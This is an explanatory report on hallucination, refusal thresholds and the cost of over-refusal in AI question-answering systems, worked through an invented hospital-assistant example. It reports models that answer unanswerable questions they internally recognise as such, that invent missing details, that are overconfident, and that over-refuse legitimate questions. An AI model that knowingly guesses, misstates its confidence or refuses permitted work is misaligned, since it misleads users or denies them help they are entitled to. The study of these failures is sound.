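| Invented example | 90% | 5% | 865 | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Vladika and colleagues | 46% | 1% | 945 | 5.7% | 25.5% |
| *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | 86% | 27% | 670 | 2.1% | 10.1% |

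### When errors are correlated

Errors are often not independent, because one bad passage can cause errors in several claims. In the invented example, five-claim answers contain an average of 0.058 unsupported claims, however those claims are distributed. If unsupported claims always came in groups of five, only 1.2% of answers would contain any, but all five claims in those answers would be unsupported.

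Counts published by Das and colleagues can be used to test the assumption that errors are independent. They studied eight systems that answer questions about the GDPR and a national civil code. When GPT-4 used a keyword search on the GDPR, its answers averaged 13.5 claims, and about 3% of the claims were unsupported. If these errors were independent, about 35% of the answers would have contained at least one, and 31% did. With the much smaller Llama 3 8B on the civil code, about 15% of claims were unsupported. Independent errors would have appeared in 63% of those answers but appeared in only 46%, so they were clustered. Variation in the length of answers may account for some of the difference.

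Correlation is more dangerous when the checker tends to miss the same kind of error. Suppose that 90 of the 100 unsupported claims are invented details and 10 apply the rule for heavier adults to patients under 50 kg. If the checker catches 88 of the invented details and 2 of the misapplied rules, it still catches 90% overall, but 8 of the 10 remaining errors concern the lighter patients. A second checker with the same weakness would miss most of those 8, whereas an independent one with a 90% catch rate would probably miss only one of the 10 remaining errors.

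A different checker may not give a clear result either. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, ran two checkers on the same 2,000 claims. One found 28.8% unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were found unsupported by both. The audit treats neither checker as authoritative. As with accuracy, a requirement has to specify who or what makes the judgement, and people should check a sample of the judgements by hand.

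Some errors are hard for every checker to catch. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from American legal briefs and added AI-written summaries of cases, making 1,300 test items in all. GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the errors. It was good at spotting cases that do not exist but caught only 52.8% of wrong page references. Its F1 score, which combines catching errors and avoiding false alarms, was 55%, which implies that about six in ten of its alarms were false. GPT-5 often lacked the page numbers or commercial databases that a lawyer would have used.

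The most worrying result for a hospital comes from Abbas and colleagues, who gave their altered passages to a standard entailment model. It did no better than chance at distinguishing answers based on the passages from answers given from memory. One of the models tested gave 35 answers from memory, and none of the passages cited for them contained the value in the answer. The entailment model still gave those answers a higher average support score than the answers that had used the passages. A checker that can overlook a changed date may also overlook a changed dose, so testers should edit figures in copies of the guideline and count how many mismatches the checker detects.

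### Does retrieval remove hallucination?

Companies that sell legal research tools have said that retrieval, or searching for documents before answering, solves the problem of hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues point out that this can be true only if it means that the links lead to real documents. A tool could meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question, whether or not the case supported the answer.

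"Hallucination-Free?" tested legal research providers' claims that their AI tools avoid hallucinations. The tests ran between March and May 2024 and used 202 questions, registered in advance to prevent selective reporting. The questions included bar exam problems, recent changes in the law and false premises. Legal experts graded the answers by hand, and another grader, working independently on a sample, agreed with 85.4% of the verdicts. About 17% of responses from Lexis+ AI contained a false statement or a false claim about a source, compared with slightly more from Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI and 33% from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. All three did better than GPT-4 without retrieval.

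Refusals can make a system look more reliable than it is. Ask Practical Law AI gave no answer, or one without citations, to 62% of the questions, far more than Lexis+ AI. Among the remaining responses, nearly half contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

These products have changed since 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but newer tests still find the same kind of error. Das and colleagues' best system overall, GPT-5 with a keyword search, made at least one unsupported claim in 8.3% of answers about the civil code and 20.1% of answers about the GDPR. On a separate set of questions written by a legal expert, the figures were 33.8% and 22.5%. Most of the affected answers in the main test contained only one such claim, which makes the errors less serious but harder to notice.

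More searching can even make a model's citations less accurate. Onweller and colleagues varied how many searches and other steps a model could take before writing. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's cited facts that matched their sources fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. Onweller and colleagues suggest the models were overloaded with information.

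AI errors continue to appear in court filings. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October 2026 review by a US federal court of filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker cannot show an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants wrote with AI, and many of the errors may come from chatbots that did not search for anything.

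In medicine, the best-known test is SourceCheckup (2025), which uses a language model to judge whether models' answers to medical questions are supported by the web sources they cite. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that half or more of the answers were not fully supported.

Zhang and colleagues still found large gaps in support after making the task easier by giving 14 models the relevant sections of four American guidelines. They asked 222 questions that could be answered from those guidelines and required an exact quotation after every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. The judge, again a language model, agreed closely with two human annotators, although both were members of the research team.

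Retrieval is worth having even though it does not eliminate hallucination. It gives the model information it may lack and gives a checker something to compare the answer with. In tests of the NICE system, far more of the model's claims had support when it could read the guideline passages.

When a citation does not fully support a claim, the evidence may still exist. Zhang and colleagues searched the sections that Claude Opus 5 had already read and found enough evidence to raise its share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. A system that refused as soon as a quotation was insufficient would have withheld many claims that the guidelines did support, so systems should search the sections they have already read before refusing.

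## Refusal: deciding when not to answer

If a second search also finds no support for a draft answer, the system should withhold it. The system can refuse in several ways, and a test that miscounts these refusals will produce the wrong coverage and error rate.

### What counts as a refusal

Suppose a nurse asks the hospital's assistant for the daily maximum of intravenous paracetamol but doesn't mention the patient's weight. The reply "probably 4 g" is a *hedge*. Testers should count it as an answer, because the nurse can act on it and it may be wrong. "4 g for adults over 50 kg, but I found no limit for lighter adults" is a *partial answer*, which answers part of the question and refuses the rest. "What does the patient weigh?" is a *clarifying question*. It is the best reply here, because the guideline gives the dose once the weight is known. Testers should supply the weight and grade the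 assistant's next reply. A hand-off to the on-call pharmacist counts as a refusal, though it helps the nurse more than a bare "I don't know".

Policy refusals result from a model's content rules rather than from missing support. A nurse treating an overdose might ask how much paracetamol is toxic, and a model might decline because the question resembles one about self-harm. The answer is in the guideline, so adding documents would not help. In Gringras's alprazolam case, Claude Opus gave the tapering schedule to a psychiatrist but not to a patient, so it did not lack the information. A hospital should log policy refusals separately because fixing them requires changing the content rules, while better documents or a better search can fix refusals caused by missing support.

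Published tests differ on what counts as abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) leaves out policy refusals but counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, adds caveats or answers only part of the question. It contains more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, for one of six reasons: nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the answer may have changed since the model's training, the answer depends on personal opinion, the context lacks a key detail, or the user's intention is unclear. In one example, a dog owner with a prescription for 5 mg/kg of prednisone asks how much to give but doesn't state the dog's weight. A plain "I don't know" would be a poor reply to that question. It would also be a poor reply to a question with a false premise, which the system should point out.

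### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when to refuse goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters and analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in a 1970 paper. Let p be the probability that the draft is right. A right answer brings a gain b, a wrong answer a loss c, and a refusal a loss r. Answering is then worth pb − (1 − p)c on average, and refusing is worth −r. The system should answer only if

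$$pb - (1-p)c > -r, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{c-r}{b+c}$$

With b = 1, c = 9 and r = 0, the threshold is 0.9. Even a draft with an 80% chance of being right would lose 1 point on average (0.8 − 1.8).

The threshold falls as refusals become more harmful. If r = 2, perhaps because the pharmacist takes an hour to reply, the threshold drops to 0.7. If a wrong answer does no more harm than no answer, the threshold drops to zero and the system should always answer. A good hand-off can make r negative because it gives the nurse something useful, and with r = −0.5 the threshold rises to 0.95. In practice, r depends mostly on what else the user can turn to.

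The loss c also varies from question to question. It might be 1 for a question about the pharmacy's opening hours, which gives a threshold of 0.5, and 99 for a question about the dose of a dangerous drug, which gives a threshold of 0.99. A single threshold would be too strict for some questions or too lax for others. Separate thresholds avoid this, but the system then has to recognise which questions are dangerous, and it can get that wrong too.

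Chow's rule does not check whether an answer is supported. On its own, it would release the claim that patients can take paracetamol with or without food, which is very likely true but has no source in the approved documents. A system meant to give only supported answers has to check for support first and apply the threshold only to drafts that pass.

### Error rate against coverage

Suppose version B of the hospital assistant is version A with a gate added. Version A drafts answers to all 1,000 test questions and gets 100 wrong. The gate ranks the drafts by confidence score and releases those above a threshold. The table gives invented results, with scores based on b = 1, c = 9 and r = 0.

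| Questions answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 0 |
| 900 | 90% | 56 | 6.2% | 340 |
| 800 | 80% | 30 | 3.8% | 500 |
| 700 | 70% | 14 | 2.0% | 560 |
| 600 | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 540 |
| 500 | 50% | 3 | 0.6% | 470 |

Plotting the error rate against coverage gives the *error–coverage curve*, known in the technical literature as the risk–coverage curve. If the score were useless, the gate would refuse at random and the curve would be flat at 10%. If the score were perfect, all 100 wrong drafts would be at the bottom of the ranking, and the system could answer 900 questions without an error.

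The best total is at 700 answers. Going from 600 to 700 adds 100 drafts, of which 92 are right. Going from 700 to 800 adds another 100, of which 84 are right, and Chow's rule requires 90%. The threshold of 0.9 thus applies to the least certain answers released, and the error rate among all the answers is much lower than 10%. A well-chosen gate therefore also withholds many correct drafts. Version B refused 300 times, and 214 of the drafts it withheld were right.

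Two systems can be compared fairly only at equal coverage, meaning when they answer the same share of questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers, but the second gives far more right ones. These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to refuse, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

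Researchers often summarise the curve by the area beneath it, which allows a single ranking of systems but includes levels of coverage that nobody would use. A hospital with a 2% limit on errors would do better to compare how many questions each system can answer without exceeding that limit.

### Where confidence scores come from

Chow's rule uses the probability that a draft is correct, but a system has only a confidence score to use instead. A good score ranks correct drafts above incorrect ones. It should also be *calibrated*, which means, for example, that 90% of drafts scored 0.9 are correct.

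A confidence score can rank answers fairly well and still be badly calibrated. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had the open model Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions and then judge whether each of its answers was true. They used the probability of the word "True" as the score and released only answers whose score met a threshold. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, this method released answers to 71% of the questions, and 35.7% of those answers were wrong. Terven and colleagues then used 500 graded answers to convert the scores into more realistic probabilities. The share of questions answered fell to 20.2% and the error rate to 23.0%, although the ranking of the answers had not changed.

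**Token probabilities** are the source of confidence scores that needs the least computation. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. A low average suggests doubt, but these probabilities reflect the wording more than the facts. A popular misconception can score high, and a correct answer with many possible wordings can score low. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on three sets of factual questions and found that only about 59% of the drafts withheld on this basis were wrong, compared with 85% for a score based on agreement between sampled answers. On mathematics problems, however, *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) found that the lowest token probability in an answer worked about as well as agreement.

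To measure **agreement between repeated samples**, the system asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. This would catch a model that gives three different birthdays for the same person, but it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. If the assistant always applies the rule for heavier adults, it will write "4 g" in all ten samples and get a perfect score. Sampling also multiplies the computation needed for each question.

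**Stated confidence** is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models list the facts that a question required, rate their confidence in each fact from 0 to 1, and answer only if the average reached a threshold. The 817 multiple-choice questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. At a threshold of 0.9, wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, and the models still answered 87.6% of the questions.

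The ratings bunched together, however, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7% and would have given an operator little control. About 69% of the refusals at 0.9 withheld answers that the same models got right when they had to answer. As version B shows, that alone does not make a gate bad. The models lost roughly two right answers for each wrong one they avoided. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right one does good and refusing does no harm, so the gate would suit a hospital but might not suit a quiz app.

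**A separate trained selector** learns from graded drafts. It can be a second language model or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the first model's internal activations. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) suggests why a probe might help. It found that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution and then answer it anyway. But a selector learns any mistakes in the grading, and it may work poorly on questions unlike those it was trained on. Developers also need to refit a probe whenever they retrain the model it reads.

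### Why models guess

Much of the trouble with confidence comes from how developers train and test models, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their 2025 preprint.

The argument starts from the premise that rare facts, such as birthdays that appear only once in the training text, produce errors. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that when the training text never gives a person's birthday, the trained model would be the same whatever the date was. The date can therefore be treated as if it were drawn at random after training, so no model could guess it better than chance.

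This works because the proof assumes that each fact is random and unrelated to the others. Many medical facts are not like that. A model can partly infer a dose from those of similar drugs, though this can also produce a plausible but wrong dose. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because models have often invented references even though most books and articles are mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues point this out and attribute it to poor models. Most importantly, the premise covers only the first stage of training. Later training can teach a model to refuse, and a system that reads the guideline does not have to rely on the model's memory, so the premise does not show that a finished product must make these errors.

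The next premise, that accuracy-only scoring makes guessing the best policy, is arithmetic and hard to dispute. In Chow's terms, such a test sets b = 1 and both c and r to zero, so the threshold is zero and even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday is worth making. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and refused 63.2%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranked higher. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so the original ranking had penalised GPT-5-mini for refusing to answer, not for any lack of knowledge.

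One could object that users don't mark answers like an exam, and that a scoring rule affects a model only if developers train or choose models by it. The conclusion therefore depends on developers doing so, which is the weakest part of the argument. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the benchmarks that companies publicise and did not observe how companies make these decisions. GPT-5-mini is a counterexample, since OpenAI released it despite its lower accuracy. Kalai and colleagues also accept that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, which happened while most leaderboards still scored accuracy alone.

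### Evidence from unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* gives more direct evidence that training for right answers can discourage refusal. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1, with versions that lacked this training. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when they should have abstained. On mathematics and science problems with necessary information removed, they often invented the missing details and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning included doubts. Longer reasoning made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally worse at abstaining.

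Kirichenko and colleagues also tracked one family of models, Tülu 3, across its training stages. The stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention, as expected from the argument about incentives.

Model size had almost no effect on abstention. Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. Results varied far more between question sets, from near-perfect on one about unknowable facts to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. A carefully written instruction to abstain helped, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

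The tested models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are out of date. The automated judge also disagreed with human labels in about one case in eight. Even so, the pattern is a reason not to assume that a model with better exam results will be better at refusing.

### Stating the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. A model that gains 1 point for a right answer, loses L points for a wrong one and gets 0 for refusing should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). This is Chow's rule with b = 1, c = L and r = 0. A penalty of 3 gives a threshold of 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9.

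They tested the idea in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and says "I don't know" if they don't. The table shows the safeguard's effect when the question stated no scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers are derived from the published scores.

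| Model | Right, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the safeguard reduced wrong answers by 30 percentage points and right answers by 7. Most users would probably welcome that, but it would lower the model's position on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

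Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in each question. It gave credit for refusing, equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for a wrong answer. The models refused more as the penalty rose, with one exception. The safeguard now improved every model's score at every penalty. With a penalty of 1, for example, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer competing on this kind of test would have a reason to adopt the safeguard.

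The result at zero penalty is less impressive than it sounds, because refusing has no benefit there and the researchers changed the safeguard to choose the better of the two answers. The test also showed that the models were very overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by refusing every question. Models became more cautious when told the stakes, but they still answered far too often.

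Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. This matters less in a hospital, where developers can write the penalty for wrong answers into the assistant's standing instructions, though they would still have to measure whether the model follows them.

### AA-Omniscience

Some benchmarks already penalise mistakes. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 hard factual questions to models without letting them search. The questions cover 42 topics, including law and health, and the instructions say that refusing is better than answering wrongly. The score is

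$$100 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

so a refusal or a partly right answer counts as zero. At launch in 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, managed 4.8. A program that refused everything would have come fourth.

The current scores in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are far higher, even though the October 2026 revision lowered most models' scores by removing questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so about 12% of its replies must be wrong and the remaining 9% are refusals or partly right answers.

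The score subtracts as much for a mistake as it adds for a right answer, which puts Chow's threshold at 0.5, too low for drug doses. If each mistake lost 9 points instead, the same replies would score about −29, and refusing everything would again be better. This shows how much a ranking depends on the assumed penalty for a mistake, but it doesn't predict how Fable 5.2 would behave in a hospital, because the model might refuse more often if the instructions stated such a penalty.

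The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all the replies that were not fully right:

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{refused}}$$

Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is roughly 57%, even though only about 13% of its answers graded right or wrong are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, with just 1.7 billion parameters, is third at 8%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the tiny MiniCPM5-1B first, at 1%. There are many questions small models can't answer correctly, but they can do well on this measure by refusing nearly all of them. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that a model with no Māori can simply say so, whereas a model with a little has to estimate how reliable its answers are. Buyers should therefore always read the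 hallucination rate alongside accuracy.

### Training a model to refuse, or adding a selector

Developers can train the model itself to output "I don't know", or leave the model unchanged and use a separate selector to choose which drafts to release. Several experiments in 2026 compared the two approaches.

Zhang and colleagues studied TruthRL, a training method that gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a mistake. It produced fewer errors than a selector added to the untrained model, at equal coverage. To find out why, they split the error rate among answers into parts:

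$$\text{error rate} = \frac{e_0}{k} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-k}{k}\,G_{\text{ref}}$$

Here e<sub>0</sub> is the original model's error rate when it answers every question, and k is the coverage. G<sub>ans</sub> is the net share of given answers that training corrected, and G<sub>ref</sub> is the share of refused questions that the original model would have got wrong. For version B of the hospital assistant, e<sub>0</sub> = 0.10, k = 0.7, G<sub>ans</sub> = 0 because the gate changes no answers, and G<sub>ref</sub> = 86/300. This gives 0.143 − 0.123 = 0.02, as expected.

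On average, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL refused were ones the original model would have got wrong. For a selector based on agreement between samples, the figure was 84.6%. The trained models were therefore no better than the selector at choosing what to refuse. Their advantage came from better answers, which ordinary training can also provide.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only for accuracy and added a probe to decide when to abstain. At equal coverage, the error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8 to 9 points lower than with two other methods of abstention training. The combination did better than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, but its small average advantage came entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B, and it did slightly worse on the other two.

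The stronger argument for a selector is that an operator can change its threshold at any time. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for refusing, and coverage changed by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. A hospital that decided after an incident that errors did more harm than it had assumed could raise a selector's threshold the same day, whereas retraining a TruthRL model might hardly change its coverage.

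Yang and colleagues provide contrary evidence. They trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. With reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions, two small Qwen3 models scored 0.84 and 0.85 out of 1 for these decisions on mathematics problems, compared with about 0.7 for separate probes that read only the question. Reinforcement learning left the models' original performance intact, whereas models trained to imitate the correct decisions as bare labels kept on average only 34% of theirs in mathematics and 20% in science.

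These findings conflict less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues' probes were applied to a question before it had been answered, while Zhang and colleagues' selectors could use the draft answer. When Yang and colleagues also gave the simpler methods finished answers, agreement between five samples scored 0.78 and the trained model scored 0.80. Deciding early avoids generating a draft, but the hospital assistant needs one anyway so that the checker can compare it with the guideline. A selector that uses the draft is therefore probably the better choice for the assistant.

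The gains from a selector may not carry over to new kinds of question. Terven and colleagues trained one on 8,000 graded answers to questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection. Compared with the calibrated "True" score, it raised coverage on new TriviaQA questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%. Training the model itself by reinforcement learning gave no consistent improvement, though each run used only 504 questions.

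On a different collection, NQ-Open, the same selector, without adjustment, answered 9.5% of the questions and got 43% of those answers wrong, so refusing everything would have scored better. Even at a threshold of 0.85, where a calibrated score would allow at most 15% errors, about 34% of the answers were wrong. The grading caused some of these apparent errors because it required an exact match with a reference answer. A review of 150 responses found 40 correct ones that the grader had marked wrong. With those corrected, the selector still scored slightly below zero, though the margin of error no longer ruled out a small gain.

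Some statistical methods guarantee a limit on errors, but they also assume that new questions resemble the old ones. A hospital that buys a selector fitted to trivia, or even to another hospital's questions, should expect to refit it on graded questions from its own wards before relying on any threshold.

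## Usefulness: what refusals cost

A simple argument for systems that refuse to give unsupported answers is that a wrong answer can harm someone and a refusal cannot, so a system should refuse when in doubt. The Government Digital Service takes a similar position on GOV.UK Chat, preferring a partial answer or none to a misleading one.

Refusals can do harm, as wrong answers can, although a nurse will catch some of the wrong answers. If a system refuses to answer a nurse's question about a dose and the on-call pharmacist takes an hour to reply, the patient may get the medicine an hour late. If the nurse asks a colleague instead, the colleague may misremember the dose.

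Refusals can also lead people to work around the system, for example by rephrasing a question until the assistant answers. Some people in the first GOV.UK Chat pilot got no answer only because of their wording, and users who notice this have a reason to keep trying. But repeated attempts can make a wrong answer more likely. Version B's gate lets through 14 of 100 wrong drafts. If a nurse asked three times and each attempt had an independent 14% chance of getting a wrong draft past the gate, she would get a wrong answer 36% of the time (1 − 0.86³). Real attempts are correlated, so the true figure would be lower.

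A refusal can contain a false claim. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants on news questions. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), describes Perplexity replying that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had no information on why people hate Tesla, when RTP had published articles about it. If an AI system in a hospital replied "there is no guideline on this", a nurse could believe that no limit exists. "I did not find a guideline" is safer because it describes only the search.

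Even if refusals were harmless, "refuse when in doubt" would be a poor rule, because there is some doubt about every draft. A system that refuses everything meets any limit on errors because it gives no wrong answers, but it is useless and, like Wu and colleagues' hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing, potentially dangerous.

A minimum coverage requirement rules out that system, but a developer could still reach 70% by answering questions about visiting hours and refusing those about doses. The hospital should therefore set a minimum for each important type of question. The EBU and BBC toolkit for AI developers lists refusing legitimate news questions as an error, alongside an over-confident tone.

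### What happens to the refused questions

Version A gives 100 wrong answers to the 1,000 test questions. Version B gives 14 and refuses 300 questions. If all 300 go to a pharmacist who errs 1% of the time, there are 3 more errors, or 17 in all. If staff guess and err 40% of the time, there are 120 more, or 134 in all, and the hospital would have been better off with version A. The two versions break even when the fall-back error rate f satisfies

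$$14 + 300f = 100, \quad \text{so} \quad f = \frac{86}{300} \approx 29\%$$

This is also version A's error rate on the same 300 questions, since 86 of the withheld drafts were wrong. Refusing a group of questions reduces errors only if the fall-back gets fewer of them wrong than the system would have.

The relevant figure is the fall-back's error rate on refused questions, which may be harder than average for people too. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people to look for animals in photographs that an AI system had passed to them. People were right about 66.3% of the photographs that the AI model had classified correctly, but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong. A pharmacist who errs on 1% of everyday questions may therefore err on more than 1% of the questions that version B refuses.

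The next table uses version B's invented results at different levels of coverage. It adds the errors people make on the questions version B refuses, assuming the same fall-back error rate for every question.

| Questions answered | Wrong answers from the assistant | Total errors if the fall-back errs 1% of the time | Total at 10% | Total at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
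| 900 | 56 | 57 | 66 | 96 |
| 800 | 30 | 32 | 50 | 110 |
| 700 | 14 | 17 | 44 | 134 |
| 600 | 6 | 10 | 46 | 166 |
| 500 | 3 | 8 | 53 | 203 |

If the fall-back is the excellent pharmacist, the total keeps falling as the assistant refuses more. If the fall-back errs 10% of the time, the assistant should answer 700 questions. If the fall-back is guessing, the assistant should answer 900 questions and refuse only the 100 it is least sure about.

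*Over-refusal* means refusing a question the system could have answered correctly and with support. Up to 214 of version B's 300 refusals are over-refusals, fewer if some of the correct drafts lacked support. The table leaves out the pharmacist's time. At five minutes a call, the 300 refusals would take 25 hours, including almost 18 hours on questions the assistant had answered correctly in its drafts. Too many refusals also make the fall-back worse, because an overloaded pharmacist replies later and probably makes more mistakes.

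Bondi and colleagues took workload into account when they chose how often their system should defer to a person, and settled on 1% of photographs. They estimated that people would then review about 1,000 photographs a month instead of 109,000, which would take at most 3 hours instead of 302.

### Putting a price on refusal

Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold for answering at (c − r)/(b + c), where b is the gain from a right answer, c is the loss from a wrong one, and r is the loss from a refusal. If b = 1 and c = 9, the threshold is 0.9 when r = 0, 0.7 when r = 2, and 0.3 when r = 6.

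At a threshold of 0.3, the system would release some drafts that are more likely wrong than right, because refusing them would lose more points. For example, a draft with a 40% chance of being right loses 5 points on average (0.4 − 5.4), while a refusal loses 6. Version B's software is the same in all three cases, but its best coverage level in the table would rise from 70% to 90% to 100%, and the error rate among its answers would rise from 2% to 6.2% to 10%.

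The hospital can estimate r from the fall-back. If people err at a rate f after a refusal and the delay costs d, a refusal is worth (1 − f)b − fc − d. Substituting this for −r gives

$$\text{threshold} = 1 - f - \frac{d}{b+c}$$

If the delay carries no penalty, the system should answer whenever its draft is more likely to be right than the fall-back. A value of r = 2 could represent a fall-back that is wrong 30% of the time and causes no delay, and r = 6 could represent one that is wrong 40% of the time and has a delay penalty of 3.

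One threshold may not suit both the day and night shifts in a hospital. Suppose half the questions come at night, when staff can't reach the pharmacist and guess with a 40% error rate. Over a day and a night, version B leads to about 76 errors, still fewer than version A's 100. But the 150 refusals at night lead to 60 wrong guesses, while releasing those drafts would have led to only about 43 wrong answers.

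Improving the fall-back can reduce errors much more than adjusting the software. Lowering the night threshold to 0.6, so that the assistant answers 90% of questions, would reduce night-time errors from 67 to 48. Paying for a night pharmacist who errs 1% of the time would reduce them to about 9.

**Emergencies** make delay more harmful, but they often make wrong answers more harmful too. Suppose c rises to 99 and the fall-back errs 10% of the time. If the penalty for delay is 10, the threshold is 0.8. If it is 40, the threshold is 0.5. Knowing that a situation is an emergency therefore isn't enough to decide whether the assistant should take more risks. It is better to avoid the choice where possible. Pharmacists can write and approve answers to common emergency questions in advance. For other questions, the assistant can immediately show the guideline passages it found, with an emergency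 phone number.

The supplier should not set these costs alone. A wrong answer leaves a record that points to the supplier, while a harmful refusal may appear only as a late dose in a patient's notes. A supplier that expects blame only for wrong answers will probably set r too low. A company that loses users when its consumer chatbot refuses has an incentive to set it too high. The hospital sees both kinds of harm, so it should set the costs, with advice from pharmacists, patients and nurses on every shift. It should write down its reasons and revise the costs as it learns what happens after refusals. Legal liability for a harmful refusal is a separate matter.

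### Chatbots that stopped refusing

Consumer chatbots now answer almost everything, so they are an obvious fallback for people a stricter system has refused. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests the leading chatbots on false claims in the news. According to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the share of prompts the chatbots didn't answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to 0% in August 2025, while the share of replies repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

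The table also includes figures for June 2025, from a monthly report by NewsGuard (2025), and for July, from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column and the August shares of debunked claims are calculated from the other figures.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | No response | Debunked the claim | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
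| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Whether the chatbots improved over the year depends on how bad a refusal is. NewsGuard's (2025) press release also gives a broader failure rate, which counts refusals as failures and fell from 49% to 35%. With b = 1 and c = 9, the change was an improvement only if the penalty for a refusal is above about 4.5, half the penalty for a false answer. If the penalty for a false answer is just 1, the penalty for a refusal has to be above only about 0.1.

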